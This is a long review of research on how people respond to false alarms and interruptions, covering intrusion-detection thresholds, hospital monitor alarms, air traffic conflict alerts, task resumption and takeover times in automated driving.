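A designer can reduce false alerts by making the detector stricter, but it will then miss more attacks. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers apply to human observers, describes the same trade-off in machines. The detector in the example has a sensitivity, d′, of about 5.4. If its scores for attacks and for harmless events form two bell curves of equal width, changing the threshold for an alert leaves d′ the same and has these effects:

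| False-positive rate | False alerts per day | Attacks caught per day | Attacks missed per day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 19.1 | 0.9 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 64% |

At the strictest setting, analysts get 990 fewer false alerts a day, but the detector misses an attack about every ten hours instead of every five days. These figures are only illustrative, because real scores rarely follow such neat curves.

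The best setting depends on the cost of each kind of error. With a PPV of 2 percent, checking an alert is worthwhile if ignoring a real attack would cost more than about 50 times as much as the check. Many intrusions probably would, so a low PPV alone does not justify ignoring alerts if there are enough people to check them. Acting on every alert without checking it, however, would disrupt harmless activity 1,000 times a day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on a waiting time. It rejects acting on every signal because that would be too costly, and ignoring every signal because that would make the detector useless.

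### How people respond to unreliable alerts

After false alerts, people may respond to later ones more slowly or not at all. Breznitz called this the cry-wolf phenomenon in 1984. In 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported a more specific pattern called probability matching, in which people respond to about the share of alarms they expect to be true.

Probability matching leads to unnecessary mistakes. Suppose 75 percent of alarms are true and a person cannot tell which. Responding to every alarm is right 75 percent of the time, while responding to a random 75 percent of them is right only 62.5 percent of the time, because the person ignores some true alarms and still answers some false ones. In the security example, an analyst who matched would respond to about 20 of the 1,020 daily alerts. If the analyst chose them at random, they would include a real attack only about once every two and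 a half days.

Unreliable alerts can also affect what people do when there is no alert. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, distinguishes compliance, the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, from reliance, the tendency to refrain from acting when there is none. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance. In the security example, an event that causes no alert has about a one in five million chance of being an attack, so analysts would have good reason to rely on the absence of an alert even if they distrusted every alert.

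Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance with alerts is separate from their reliance on the alert system. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to combine two readings, compare the result with a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds, and press a key if the value was outside it, as it was in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alerts. Of the other three groups, one heard a voice alert that was always right, one heard an alert that gave 32 false alarms, and one heard an alert that missed 32 of the 40 out-of-range values. The researchers told participants beforehand whether to expect errors and of which kind.

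In the false-alarm group, 56 percent of alerts were true. Participants took 1.69 seconds on average to respond to the true alerts, compared with 0.41 seconds in the group whose alerts were always right. They were also slower than the group without alerts, which took 0.91 seconds on the same trials, and worse at telling failures from normal readings.

Participants still responded to 93 percent of the true alarms and accepted only 35 percent of the false ones. Dixon and colleagues conclude that they were checking the gauge before agreeing with an alert. The cry-wolf effect in this experiment was therefore mostly extra checking time, with few ignored alarms.

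False alarms also reduced reliance. Between alerts, participants in the false-alarm group tracked the target less accurately than those with perfect alerts, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge even though their system never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to distrust the whole system, or that the frequent alerts disrupted participants' tracking.

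Misses did not have the same effect on compliance. Participants whose system missed most failures responded to its few alerts in 0.37 seconds, because they knew those alerts were always true. They also caught 95 percent of the failures it missed. These students did much better than participants in the earlier complacency experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, probably because they knew their system would miss failures and saw it do so constantly.

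Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses, but each group had only about eight people, and another experiment partly conflicts with their conclusion. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned them of other aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with alerts less but tracked better. They may have stopped interrupting the tracking task for alerts they did not trust.

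### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Frequent false alarms do not always worsen experienced operators' responses to true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts warning controllers that aircraft were about to come too close together. They used radar tracks from five facilities to judge whether each alert was true and whether, and when, an aircraft changed course. Forty-seven percent of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to miss them.

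In this study, 53 percent of alerts were true, close to the 56 percent in the false-alarm group of the student experiment, so the PPV cannot explain the different results. A likelier explanation is that controllers were already watching the traffic and needed little time to judge whether an alert was true. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert sounded. The students had to work out a difficult reading after each alert.

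The comparison between facilities is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the controllers and traffic at the five sites may differ in many ways. It also provides little evidence about much less reliable systems. Experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African air traffic system false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). The alerts came over 11 months, or about one a day, so a system can have an extremely low PPV without giving its operators many alerts.

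Other estimates of false alerts in air traffic control depend partly on how controllers respond. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings in en-route centers were nuisances. They based these estimates on how long alerts lasted, how many received a response and when the response came, so using the percentages to explain why controllers ignore alerts would be circular.

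### False and unnecessary alarms in hospitals

Hospital staff hear far more alarms than air traffic controllers do. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced about 2.6 million alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

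Nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8 percent false. This average depends heavily on one patient with weak heart signals, whose monitor produced 45 percent of the alarms. Accuracy also varied widely by type of alarm. About 68 percent of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a form of cardiac arrest, were true, compared with 3 percent of those for an abnormally slow rhythm called ventricular bradycardia, so the overall rate would mislead a nurse judging either type.

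A true alarm may still need no response. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes valid alarms, which correctly report the patient's condition, from actionable ones, which are valid and also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In the intensive care unit of a children's hospital, 76 percent of alarms about patients' conditions were valid but only 13 percent were actionable. On a general ward the figures were 39 percent and 1 percent. Better sensors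 would remove many of the invalid alarms, but not the valid ones that need no action. Security detectors also produce valid alerts that need no action, such as when they correctly report an unusual login by an employee who is traveling.

### How fast nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours to see whether unnecessary alarms slowed them down. They looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. They then grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable ones the same patient's equipment had given in the previous two hours:

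| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, median | Intensive care, 90% answered | Ward, median | Ward, 90% answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times longer after 80 or more such alarms than after fewer than 30, although the 80-or-more group contained only 27 responses. On the ward, the median hardly changed but the slowest responses became much slower, so comparing only the medians would miss this slowdown.

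These results do not show that the earlier alarms caused the delays. The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse with a restless patient may hear many alarms and also have more to do. The nurses also knew the cameras were recording them, and four of the 36 said they responded faster because of it.

The same group later ran a larger study on one ward, with 551 hours of video, 38 nurses and 100 children. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that 50 of 11,745 alarms (0.4 percent) were actionable. After adjustment for other factors, the median response took 10.4 minutes, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time.

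Response times also varied widely with other circumstances. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Nurses caring for one patient took 3.5 minutes, and those caring for more than two took 10.6. They responded in 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention and in 10.7 if not. Nurses with less than a year's experience were about twice as fast as the others, which may mean that nurses learn to discount alarms or that new nurses are more cautious.

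Nurses also responded faster when no family member was in the room, taking 6.3 minutes compared with 11.7. They may have expected relatives to call them if something was wrong. This pattern may not hold elsewhere. Neonatal nurses surveyed in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) reported responding faster when parents were present.

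The nurses responded to actionable alarms in less than a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. The researchers attribute this speed to the nurses' intuition about which alarms are likely to be life-threatening. If so, a ten-minute median partly reflects sensible choices about which alarms can wait. But the evidence is limited because only 50 alarms were actionable. The definition of "actionable" could also favor fast responses. If a problem resolves itself before a slow nurse arrives, there may be nothing left to treat, and reviewers have to judge from the recording whether someone should have acted.

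### Whether the cause is fatigue

Drew and colleagues define alarm fatigue as desensitization caused by large numbers of alarms, many of them false or irrelevant. A slow response alone does not show alarm fatigue, because the nurse may be busy, may not have heard the alarm, or may have judged correctly that it could wait. Hospitals need to know the reason because adding staff can help busy nurses, but if nurses rightly distrust the alarms, the hospital needs better alarms.

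Investigators have sometimes inferred alarm fatigue from weak evidence. In 2010 a patient died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing. The US agency that oversees Medicare took the nurses' failure to recall them as a sign of alarm fatigue. But research on inattentional deafness suggests that people absorbed in a task can also fail to hear an alarm they trust completely.

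The student experiment is stronger evidence that false alarms slow people down, because the researchers controlled how many each group heard. However, participants knew about the false alarms before the first trial, so they may have responded more slowly because of that warning and not because they became desensitized.

The 2017 hospital results count against a short-term effect, at least on that ward, but they do not rule out a long-term one. A nurse who has heard thousands of unnecessary alarms over several years may expect the next one to be unnecessary even if the last two hours were quiet. To test this, researchers would have to change how trustworthy the alarms are for weeks or months and then measure responses to the actionable ones.

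Questionnaires measure how people feel about alarms, which may differ from how they respond. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* reports a 2024 survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital. Those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. Workdays are a rough measure of exposure to alarms, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that fatigue builds up. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care Among Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Nurses*, a 2026 study, found that nurses with more alarm fatigue were more likely to report certain reasons for missed care, such as understaffing. The correlations were weak, and understaffing could itself make alarms more tiring.

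### Reducing unnecessary alarms

Staff can remove many alarms by adjusting the settings for each patient. One patient in the San Francisco study had a long-standing irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising the limit to 150 and showing the irregular rhythm only as text would have prevented most of the noise.

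A short delay before the alarm sounds can also help, because many problems pass quickly. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87 percent of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). A 30-second delay would have silenced all of these, but staff would have learned of every longer problem 30 seconds later. That delay may be acceptable for a brief dip in oxygen when nurses take several minutes to arrive, but not for a cardiac arrest.

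Fewer alarms do not necessarily mean faster responses, so hospitals need to measure both. Some trials measure the quality of responses instead. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses in intensive care responded effectively to 38.9 percent of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9 percent afterward. An effective response meant finding the cause and dealing with it or telling a doctor. Silencing an alarm, ignoring it or responding late all counted as ineffective, so the improvement could have come without any change in speed.

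### What this means for security analysts

When Axelsson wrote in 2000, nobody had run experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. He relied on research from power stations, mills and ships, and concluded that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. His prediction that staff would ignore every alarm was too pessimistic for the air traffic controllers, who did not lose faith in their system, and for the nurses in Philadelphia, who quickly answered the few alarms that mattered even though more than 99 percent needed no action.

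Security analysts may find it harder than controllers or nurses do to pick out the important alerts. Controllers can see the aircraft and nurses know their patients, but an analyst may know nothing about the computer that caused an alert. That analyst is more like the students with the difficult gauge, who checked almost every alert and took four times as long. An investigation can take far longer than the extra 1.3 seconds the students needed, so showing the evidence beside the alert might save more time than making the alert more prominent.

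Polls in which analysts say they ignore alerts or feel overwhelmed have the same weakness as the nurses' questionnaires. A security operations center could get better evidence by planting realistic test attacks at random times and recording how quickly analysts respond. It would also need to record how busy the analysts were and how many false alerts of the same type they had recently seen. Otherwise it could mistake the effect of a heavy workload for the effect of distrust.

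Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyze false positives as closely as true positives. This would help analysts if it showed which types of alert deserve their attention. Suppose 20 of the 1,020 daily alerts in the first example are of a type that is true half the time. Those 20 would contain 10 of the roughly 20 attacks that the detector catches, and analysts who checked them first would find those 10 quickly. The other 10 or so attacks would be among the remaining 1,000 alerts, of which only about 1 percent are true.

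Attackers can exploit people's tendency to ignore alarms that are often false. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should try to get past an electronic alarm during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and less likely to respond. An attacker who knows which alerts analysts distrust could choose methods that set off only those.

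## Returning to a task after interruption and rebuilding awareness

An operator who takes an alert seriously usually has to stop another task to deal with it. This can cause delay in two ways. Operators who return to the earlier task have to find their place in it, as when a security analyst resumes an investigation after handling a more urgent alert. Operators who take over from automation have to learn the state of a process they were not following, as when a driver looks up from a phone to take control of a car. Memory can help the analyst but not the driver, who never saw what happened on the road.

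### Why people lose their place

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, proposed the theory behind most of the experiments on interruption. They define a goal as an intention to do something, which can be as small as pressing the next button. They argue that people store goals in the same way as other memories, so goals fade and people mix them up. Earlier theories often treated goals like a stack of papers, in which the suspended goal stays intact underneath the current one.

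In their model, each goal has a level of activation, and a person acts on whichever goal is most active at that moment. Thinking about a goal raises its activation, which decays when the person thinks about something else. A simplified formula for the activation m is:

m = ln(n/√T)

Here n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and T is the time since the goal was formed. If an interruption takes up all of a person's attention, n stays the same while T grows. Each time T quadruples, m falls by about 0.69. A goal that is one second old loses that much in the next 3 seconds, again in the following 12, and again in the 48 after that. Most of the loss therefore comes early in the interruption. Doubling n raises m by 0.69, so people can offset some of the decay by rehearsing what they were about to do.

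Older goals can also interfere with recall of the one the person needs. If an older goal is more active, the person will probably recall it instead. Activation fluctuates at random, so this sometimes happens even when the right goal is more active on average. Concentrating on a goal for longer makes it easier to recall now, but also makes it interfere more with later goals. In a disk-moving puzzle where people formed a new goal about every 7 seconds, Altmann and Trafton estimated that 1 to 2 seconds of concentration per goal was about right.

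Once newer goals have become more active, the person needs a cue to recall the old one. The cue can be something on the screen or a step in a familiar procedure, but the person must have linked it to the goal beforehand. A cue on the screen therefore must be visible both when the person leaves the task and when they return.

### How long it takes to resume

*Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004) distinguishes two delays. The interruption lag is the time between an alert and the start of the interrupting task, such as the time a phone rings before someone answers it. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the interrupting task and the first action in the original task.

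In one experiment, 96 students played a game in which they supplied simulated tanks with fuel and munitions. The computer interrupted each student 30 times, for 30 to 45 seconds each time, with a task of classifying radar targets as friendly or hostile. After an interruption, students took an average of 3.8 seconds to act in the game again (the resumption lag), twice the usual 1.9 seconds between actions.

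Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, tested how the length of an interruption affects the lag. Students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the computer switched them to following a moving target with the mouse. In the first experiment, they took 1.5 seconds on average to resume, compared with 0.9 seconds between actions when nothing interrupted them. A second experiment, with interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds, gave these results:

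| Length of interruption | Time to resume | Wrong next step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.24 s | 2% |
| 8 s | 1.43 s | 6% |
| 13 s | 1.52 s | 5% |
| 23 s | 1.63 s | 9% |
| 38 s | 1.72 s | 10% |
| 58 s | 1.80 s | 10% |

The times come from a logarithmic curve that Monk and colleagues fitted to the averages, which it matched closely. The lag rose quickly at first as interruptions got longer, then began to level off for interruptions somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. This may explain why some earlier researchers found that longer interruptions did no more harm than shorter ones. Gillie and Broadbent, for example, used interruptions of 30 seconds and 2.75 minutes, both beyond the steep part of the curve. They also measured performance on the whole task rather than the delay in restarting it.

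Monk and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it departed from the order the student normally followed, and they left these steps out of the resumption times. These errors, shown in the last column, may matter more to an operator than the delay, because losing half a second is rarely serious but skipping a step can be. Monk and colleagues note that investigators have partly blamed several plane crashes on interruptions to pilots' preflight checklists.

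People take longer to resume a task after a demanding interruption than after an easy one. In a third experiment, one group of students saw a blank screen during the interruption, a second group followed the moving target, and a third heard a letter every 1.6 seconds and had to say whether it came before or after the previous letter in the alphabet. The groups took 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 seconds to resume, respectively. Each extra second of the letter task added about 39 ms to the lag, compared with 11 ms for the blank screen. Monk and colleagues explain the difference by rehearsal, since people can keep the next step in mind while looking at a blank screen but not while comparing letters. Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, likewise found that people took longer to resume a puzzle after longer or more complex interruptions.

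Critics of the decay explanation say that other goals interfere with the suspended one, and that time itself has little effect. Monk and colleagues accept that interference is important, but they point out that Monk had earlier found shorter lags when interruptions were more frequent, even though more frequent interruptions should leave more old goals to interfere. He suggested that people who expected to switch back soon kept rehearsing the suspended goal.

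The resumption lag also misses some of an interruption's effect. Monk (2004), in *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance*, found that an interruption continued to affect performance after the first resumed action.

### Seconds in the laboratory and minutes in the office

Field studies of office work often report minutes instead of seconds, but the three described here measured things other than resumption lag. Gonzalez and Mark measured how long people stay on a task, and found that workers changed tasks every 3 minutes on average. Isaacs and colleagues measured the length of interruptions, and found that instant-message conversations at work lasted nearly 4.5 minutes. Avrahami and Hudson measured how long people took to respond to messages, and found that they answered half within 15 seconds and 92 percent within 5 minutes.

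Someone who leaves a report to answer a message may do other things before returning to it. A researcher who times the whole absence will record a much longer time than one who starts timing when the person reopens the report.

The work also differs. The students programming the video recorder only had to remember which button came next, and the details to enter were on a card beside the screen. An analyst returning to an investigation may have to recall which explanations the evidence has already ruled out. The analyst could click on something within two seconds and still need several minutes to recover the line of reasoning. Extending Monk and colleagues' curve to a ten-minute interruption would give a lag of only 2.2 seconds, but they warn against drawing conclusions for interruptions longer than one minute.

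Zijlstra and colleagues found little sign of harm when they interrupted people doing office work, and speculated that the workers made up for lost time by working more efficiently between interruptions. An operator with a deadline of a few seconds would not have time to do this.

### Losing track of an automated process

People who take over from automation need situation awareness, which is knowing what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley's widely used model calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a driver might see a car in the left mirror, realize that it blocks a lane change, and expect it to pass within three seconds.

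People who only supervise a process tend to have less of this awareness than people who control it, and researchers describe them as out of the loop. Merat and Jamson (2009) compared the two roles in a simulator study, *Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?* Thirty-nine drivers followed another car, once driving manually and once supervising automation that steered and kept its distance. Three times in each drive, the car in front braked hard for a reason drivers could see about three seconds in advance, such as a vehicle pulling out of a side road. The automation could only slow the car gently, so the driver had to brake.

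Drivers braked 0.4 seconds after the car in front when driving and 1.9 seconds after it when supervising. The smallest gap to that car fell from 2.5 to 1.6 seconds of travel time.

Not all of the extra 1.5 seconds reflects a loss of awareness. Merat and Jamson asked drivers to keep their feet off the pedals during automated driving, so their feet had farther to move. They also told drivers that an alarm would sound if the automation could not handle a situation, and some drivers may have seen the danger and waited for the alarm. When a vehicle pulled out of a side road, almost all the drivers braked only after the alarm, compared with 20 of the 39 when a traffic light changed.

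### How long awareness takes to return

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how awareness builds up from nothing. Thirty-four people watched animated clips, lasting 1 to 20 seconds, of a three-lane highway seen from the driver's seat, with mirrors and either four or six other cars. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a top-down view of the road and marked whether each was moving slower than their own car, faster, or at the same speed.

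Participants could judge where the cars were sooner than how fast they were moving. They put cars in the right lanes about as well after 3 seconds as after longer clips. Their car counts improved little after about 7 seconds, and their distance estimates improved little after about 12. Their judgments of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest time tested. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to find the cars before they can watch how they move. Eye tracking supports this, because participants checked the mirrors often at first and less often later.

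Participants who felt they had enough time did not place the cars significantly more accurately than those who felt rushed. A system that waits for operators to say they are ready may therefore hand over control too early.

These times could be too short or too long for real drivers. Participants were already looking at the screen when each clip began and had nothing else to do, whereas a real driver has to put down a phone and may need to steer at the same time. But a driver can often ignore cars far behind, and so may not need to know the position of every vehicle.

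In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel and colleagues tested whether drivers notice latent hazards, which are places where danger could emerge but has not yet. Drivers in a simulator did another task for more than a minute without looking at the road, then had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared. A comparison group drove the whole way and detected nearly 40 percent more hazards than the 4-second group. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as those who had driven the whole way.

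*Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) describes similar results from an experiment by Vlakveld and colleagues. Fifty people played a game on a tablet during automated driving and had either 4 or 6 seconds' notice before they had to drive. The 4-second group looked at 29 percent of the latent hazards and the 6-second group at 47 percent, still less than half. Because nobody drove manually throughout, the experiment cannot show how many hazards a continuously attentive driver would have looked at.

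All of these times are much longer than a driver needs to make a first control input, which can take as little as a second in an emergency. A driver can therefore steer for several seconds before knowing whether the next lane is clear.

An obvious danger does not seem to speed up awareness. In their 2020 experiment, Lu and colleagues showed 32 people clips in which a stationary car sometimes blocked the lane ahead. They thought this hazard might help people make sense of the scene or might distract them from everything else. The hazard made little difference to how well participants could reconstruct the traffic after clips of 3 seconds or more. It made them worse at this after 1-second clips, presumably because they stared at the obstacle and did not check the rear-view mirror. The Tempe operator also had only about a second between looking up and the collision.

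### Whether situation awareness explains anything

Explanations based on situation awareness can be circular. An investigator may infer from a late response that someone had lost awareness, and then give the loss of awareness as the reason for the delay. Merat and Jamson's experiment is open to this objection because they used braking time to measure awareness. They found that supervising drivers braked later, but separate evidence is needed to show that poor awareness was the cause.

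Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring awareness and performance separately. In the standard method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they blank the screens partway through a simulation and ask operators what was happening. Critics object that this method samples awareness only occasionally and relies heavily on memory. An operator may know where to look for a pressure reading without remembering the number. Lu and colleagues reply that many studies have linked SAGAT scores to how well people do the task.

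Participants in the 2020 experiment also had to choose whether to brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing. However, Lu and colleagues found only low to moderate correlations between the accuracy of these choices and how well people reconstructed the scene. One possible reason is that most of the cars were irrelevant to the decision. The 7 and 12 seconds from the 2017 experiment are therefore better read as the time people need to learn a traffic layout than as the time they need to make a safe decision. Samuel and colleagues' 8 seconds is closer to the time needed for a safe decision because it depends on noticing a specific danger, although a driver may look at a hazard without understanding it.

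### Displays and notes that shorten recovery

A display can help people find their place if it gives them time to prepare and keeps the right cues in view. In their 2004 experiments, Altmann and Trafton gave students a warning 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds before each interruption. During the warning, some students could still see the game and others saw a blank screen. With 8 seconds' warning, those who could see the game resumed it faster. With 2 or 4 seconds, seeing the game made no difference, and the result for 6 seconds was borderline. Altmann and Trafton suggest that people need 6 to 8 seconds to find a cue and memorize it.

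This evidence is fairly weak. The difference seems to have arisen because the blank-screen group slowed as the warnings got longer, while the other group did not speed up. When Altmann and Trafton combined all four experiments, the benefit of seeing the game was not quite statistically significant. However, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people resumed a puzzle faster if they could prepare before the interruption. Changing the visual cues during the interruption made the suspended goal harder to recall.

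An alert list that re-sorts itself while the analyst is away could do the same kind of harm. A safer design would restore the screen as the analyst left it, mark the last completed step, and show new alerts separately. The video recorder program similarly returned the cursor to its previous position. The tank game was designed to move the cursor to a corner and deselect the active window. This may be one reason its players took longer to resume, although their task was also more complex.

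Designers have to weigh this against urgency. An 8-second warning does little harm if the interruption is a routine message, but it could use up all the time available to respond to a serious alert.

When someone has to take over an automated process, preventing the loss of awareness may help more than speeding up its return. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Yang and colleagues used a strip of lights to show drivers what the automation was doing and where hazards might be. Drivers with the lights looked at the road more while the automation was active. When they took over, they were more likely to steer and less likely to slam on the brakes. Köhn and colleagues found that periodically pausing the driver's other task led to faster takeovers and better awareness, although the awareness measure relied on drivers' own ratings.

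Displays could also directly show what people are slowest to work out. In the 2017 experiment, relative speed took longest because people had to infer it from changes over time. For example, if a control-room display showed how fast a tank is filling as well as its current level, an operator wouldn't need to watch the level change to work out the rate.

None of these experiments tested handover notes, but their results suggest what the notes should contain. Operators who write a note for themselves mainly need to record the next step, because that is what they are likely to forget. Someone taking over from a colleague also needs to know the current state of the process, which way it is changing and what the colleague has already tried. Writing this down is probably safer than memorizing it. Einstein and colleagues asked people to form detailed mental plans of when, where and how they would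 carry out an intention, and found that over short delays this worked no better than rehearsing the intention.

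## Taking back control from driving automation

In well over a hundred experiments, mostly in simulators, researchers have timed how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. The times range from under a second to more than 25 seconds, partly because researchers gave drivers different amounts of time and different reasons to hurry.

### What drivers must do at Levels 2 and 3

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment. The Tempe operator had roughly these duties. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* explains that at Level 3, drivers may stop watching the road and do something else while the car is within the conditions it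 was designed for. When those conditions are about to end, or the system fails, the car issues a takeover request and the driver has a limited time to respond. At Level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe state if nobody takes over.

Some Level 3 designs give drivers plenty of time to take over. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car that shows a red steering wheel and announces that the automation will switch off in 30 seconds. A warning tone sounds every five seconds and becomes continuous for the last five. If the driver has not taken over by then, the car stops.

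Other requests come too late to be useful. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before it drifted out of its lane, and the other an average of 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than 0.69 seconds, the fastest average takeover that Zhang and colleagues found in any experiment. To keep these cars in their lanes, a driver would have had to watch the road and act before the request.

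### A takeover second by second

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath's *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)* gives a detailed timeline from the German insurers' experiment with 60 drivers. The simulated car traveled along a motorway at 120 km/h (75 mph). One group drove manually, one monitored the automation, one read articles on a tablet and one played Tetris on a tablet. The researchers chose Tetris because players find it hard to stop. The takeover request was a warning sound and a symbol of red hands on a steering wheel, which appeared in the driver's view of the road.

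Drivers usually look at the road first and then get their hands and feet into position. Ninety percent of the drivers playing Tetris on a tablet had done both within 6 to 7 seconds, while 90 percent of those monitoring the automation had their hands on the wheel after about 2.5 seconds. Much of the difference probably comes from having to put down the tablet. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers needed more time to move their arms to the controls than to perceive and understand the request, especially if their arms had far to move.

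Researchers can study the decision, which they can't observe directly, by making it harder and measuring how much longer drivers take. In Körber's experiment, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, presumably because dense traffic gave them more vehicles to check before acting.

After the first control input, the driver still has to bring the car under stable control. It took 12 to 15 seconds for 90 percent of the Tetris players to check a mirror and the speedometer, up to 5 seconds longer than manual drivers needed in the same situation. Most had switched off the automation well before that, so some had probably been driving for several seconds before they checked behind them. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake and then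 could do nothing more to prevent a collision.

A few drivers in the German experiment had not taken over after 10 seconds, when the car stopped by itself. Kuehn and colleagues concluded that it takes more than eight seconds for at least 90 percent of drivers to respond correctly. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 267 meters in eight seconds.

### What speeds up or slows down a takeover

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 mean takeover times, a few of them estimated from medians. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Much of this range reflects what researchers asked people to do. Drivers who had to brake when they saw a prominent red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, while the longest mean came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

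To find out what affects takeover time, Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences from experiments that compared two conditions directly. They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 means to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The table shows both sets of results. The model's estimates are changes from the mean of 2.15 seconds it predicts for a typical experiment, in which the driver is looking at a task on a fixed device, hears an urgent request and has no other traffic to consider.

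| Change in conditions | Direct comparisons | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Larger time budget (in the model, low instead of high urgency) | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task on a fixed device, compared with none | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | not tested |
| Any request, compared with none | −0.58 s | not included |
| Sound instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s* | −0.51 s |
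| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s* | not tested |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and no task | +1.19 s* | not tested |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s* | +0.43 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

The model works with the logarithm of takeover time, so its effects multiply. Holding a device multiplies the time by 1.26, and having to consider other traffic multiplies it by 1.20. A driver who does both would take 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 seconds on average.

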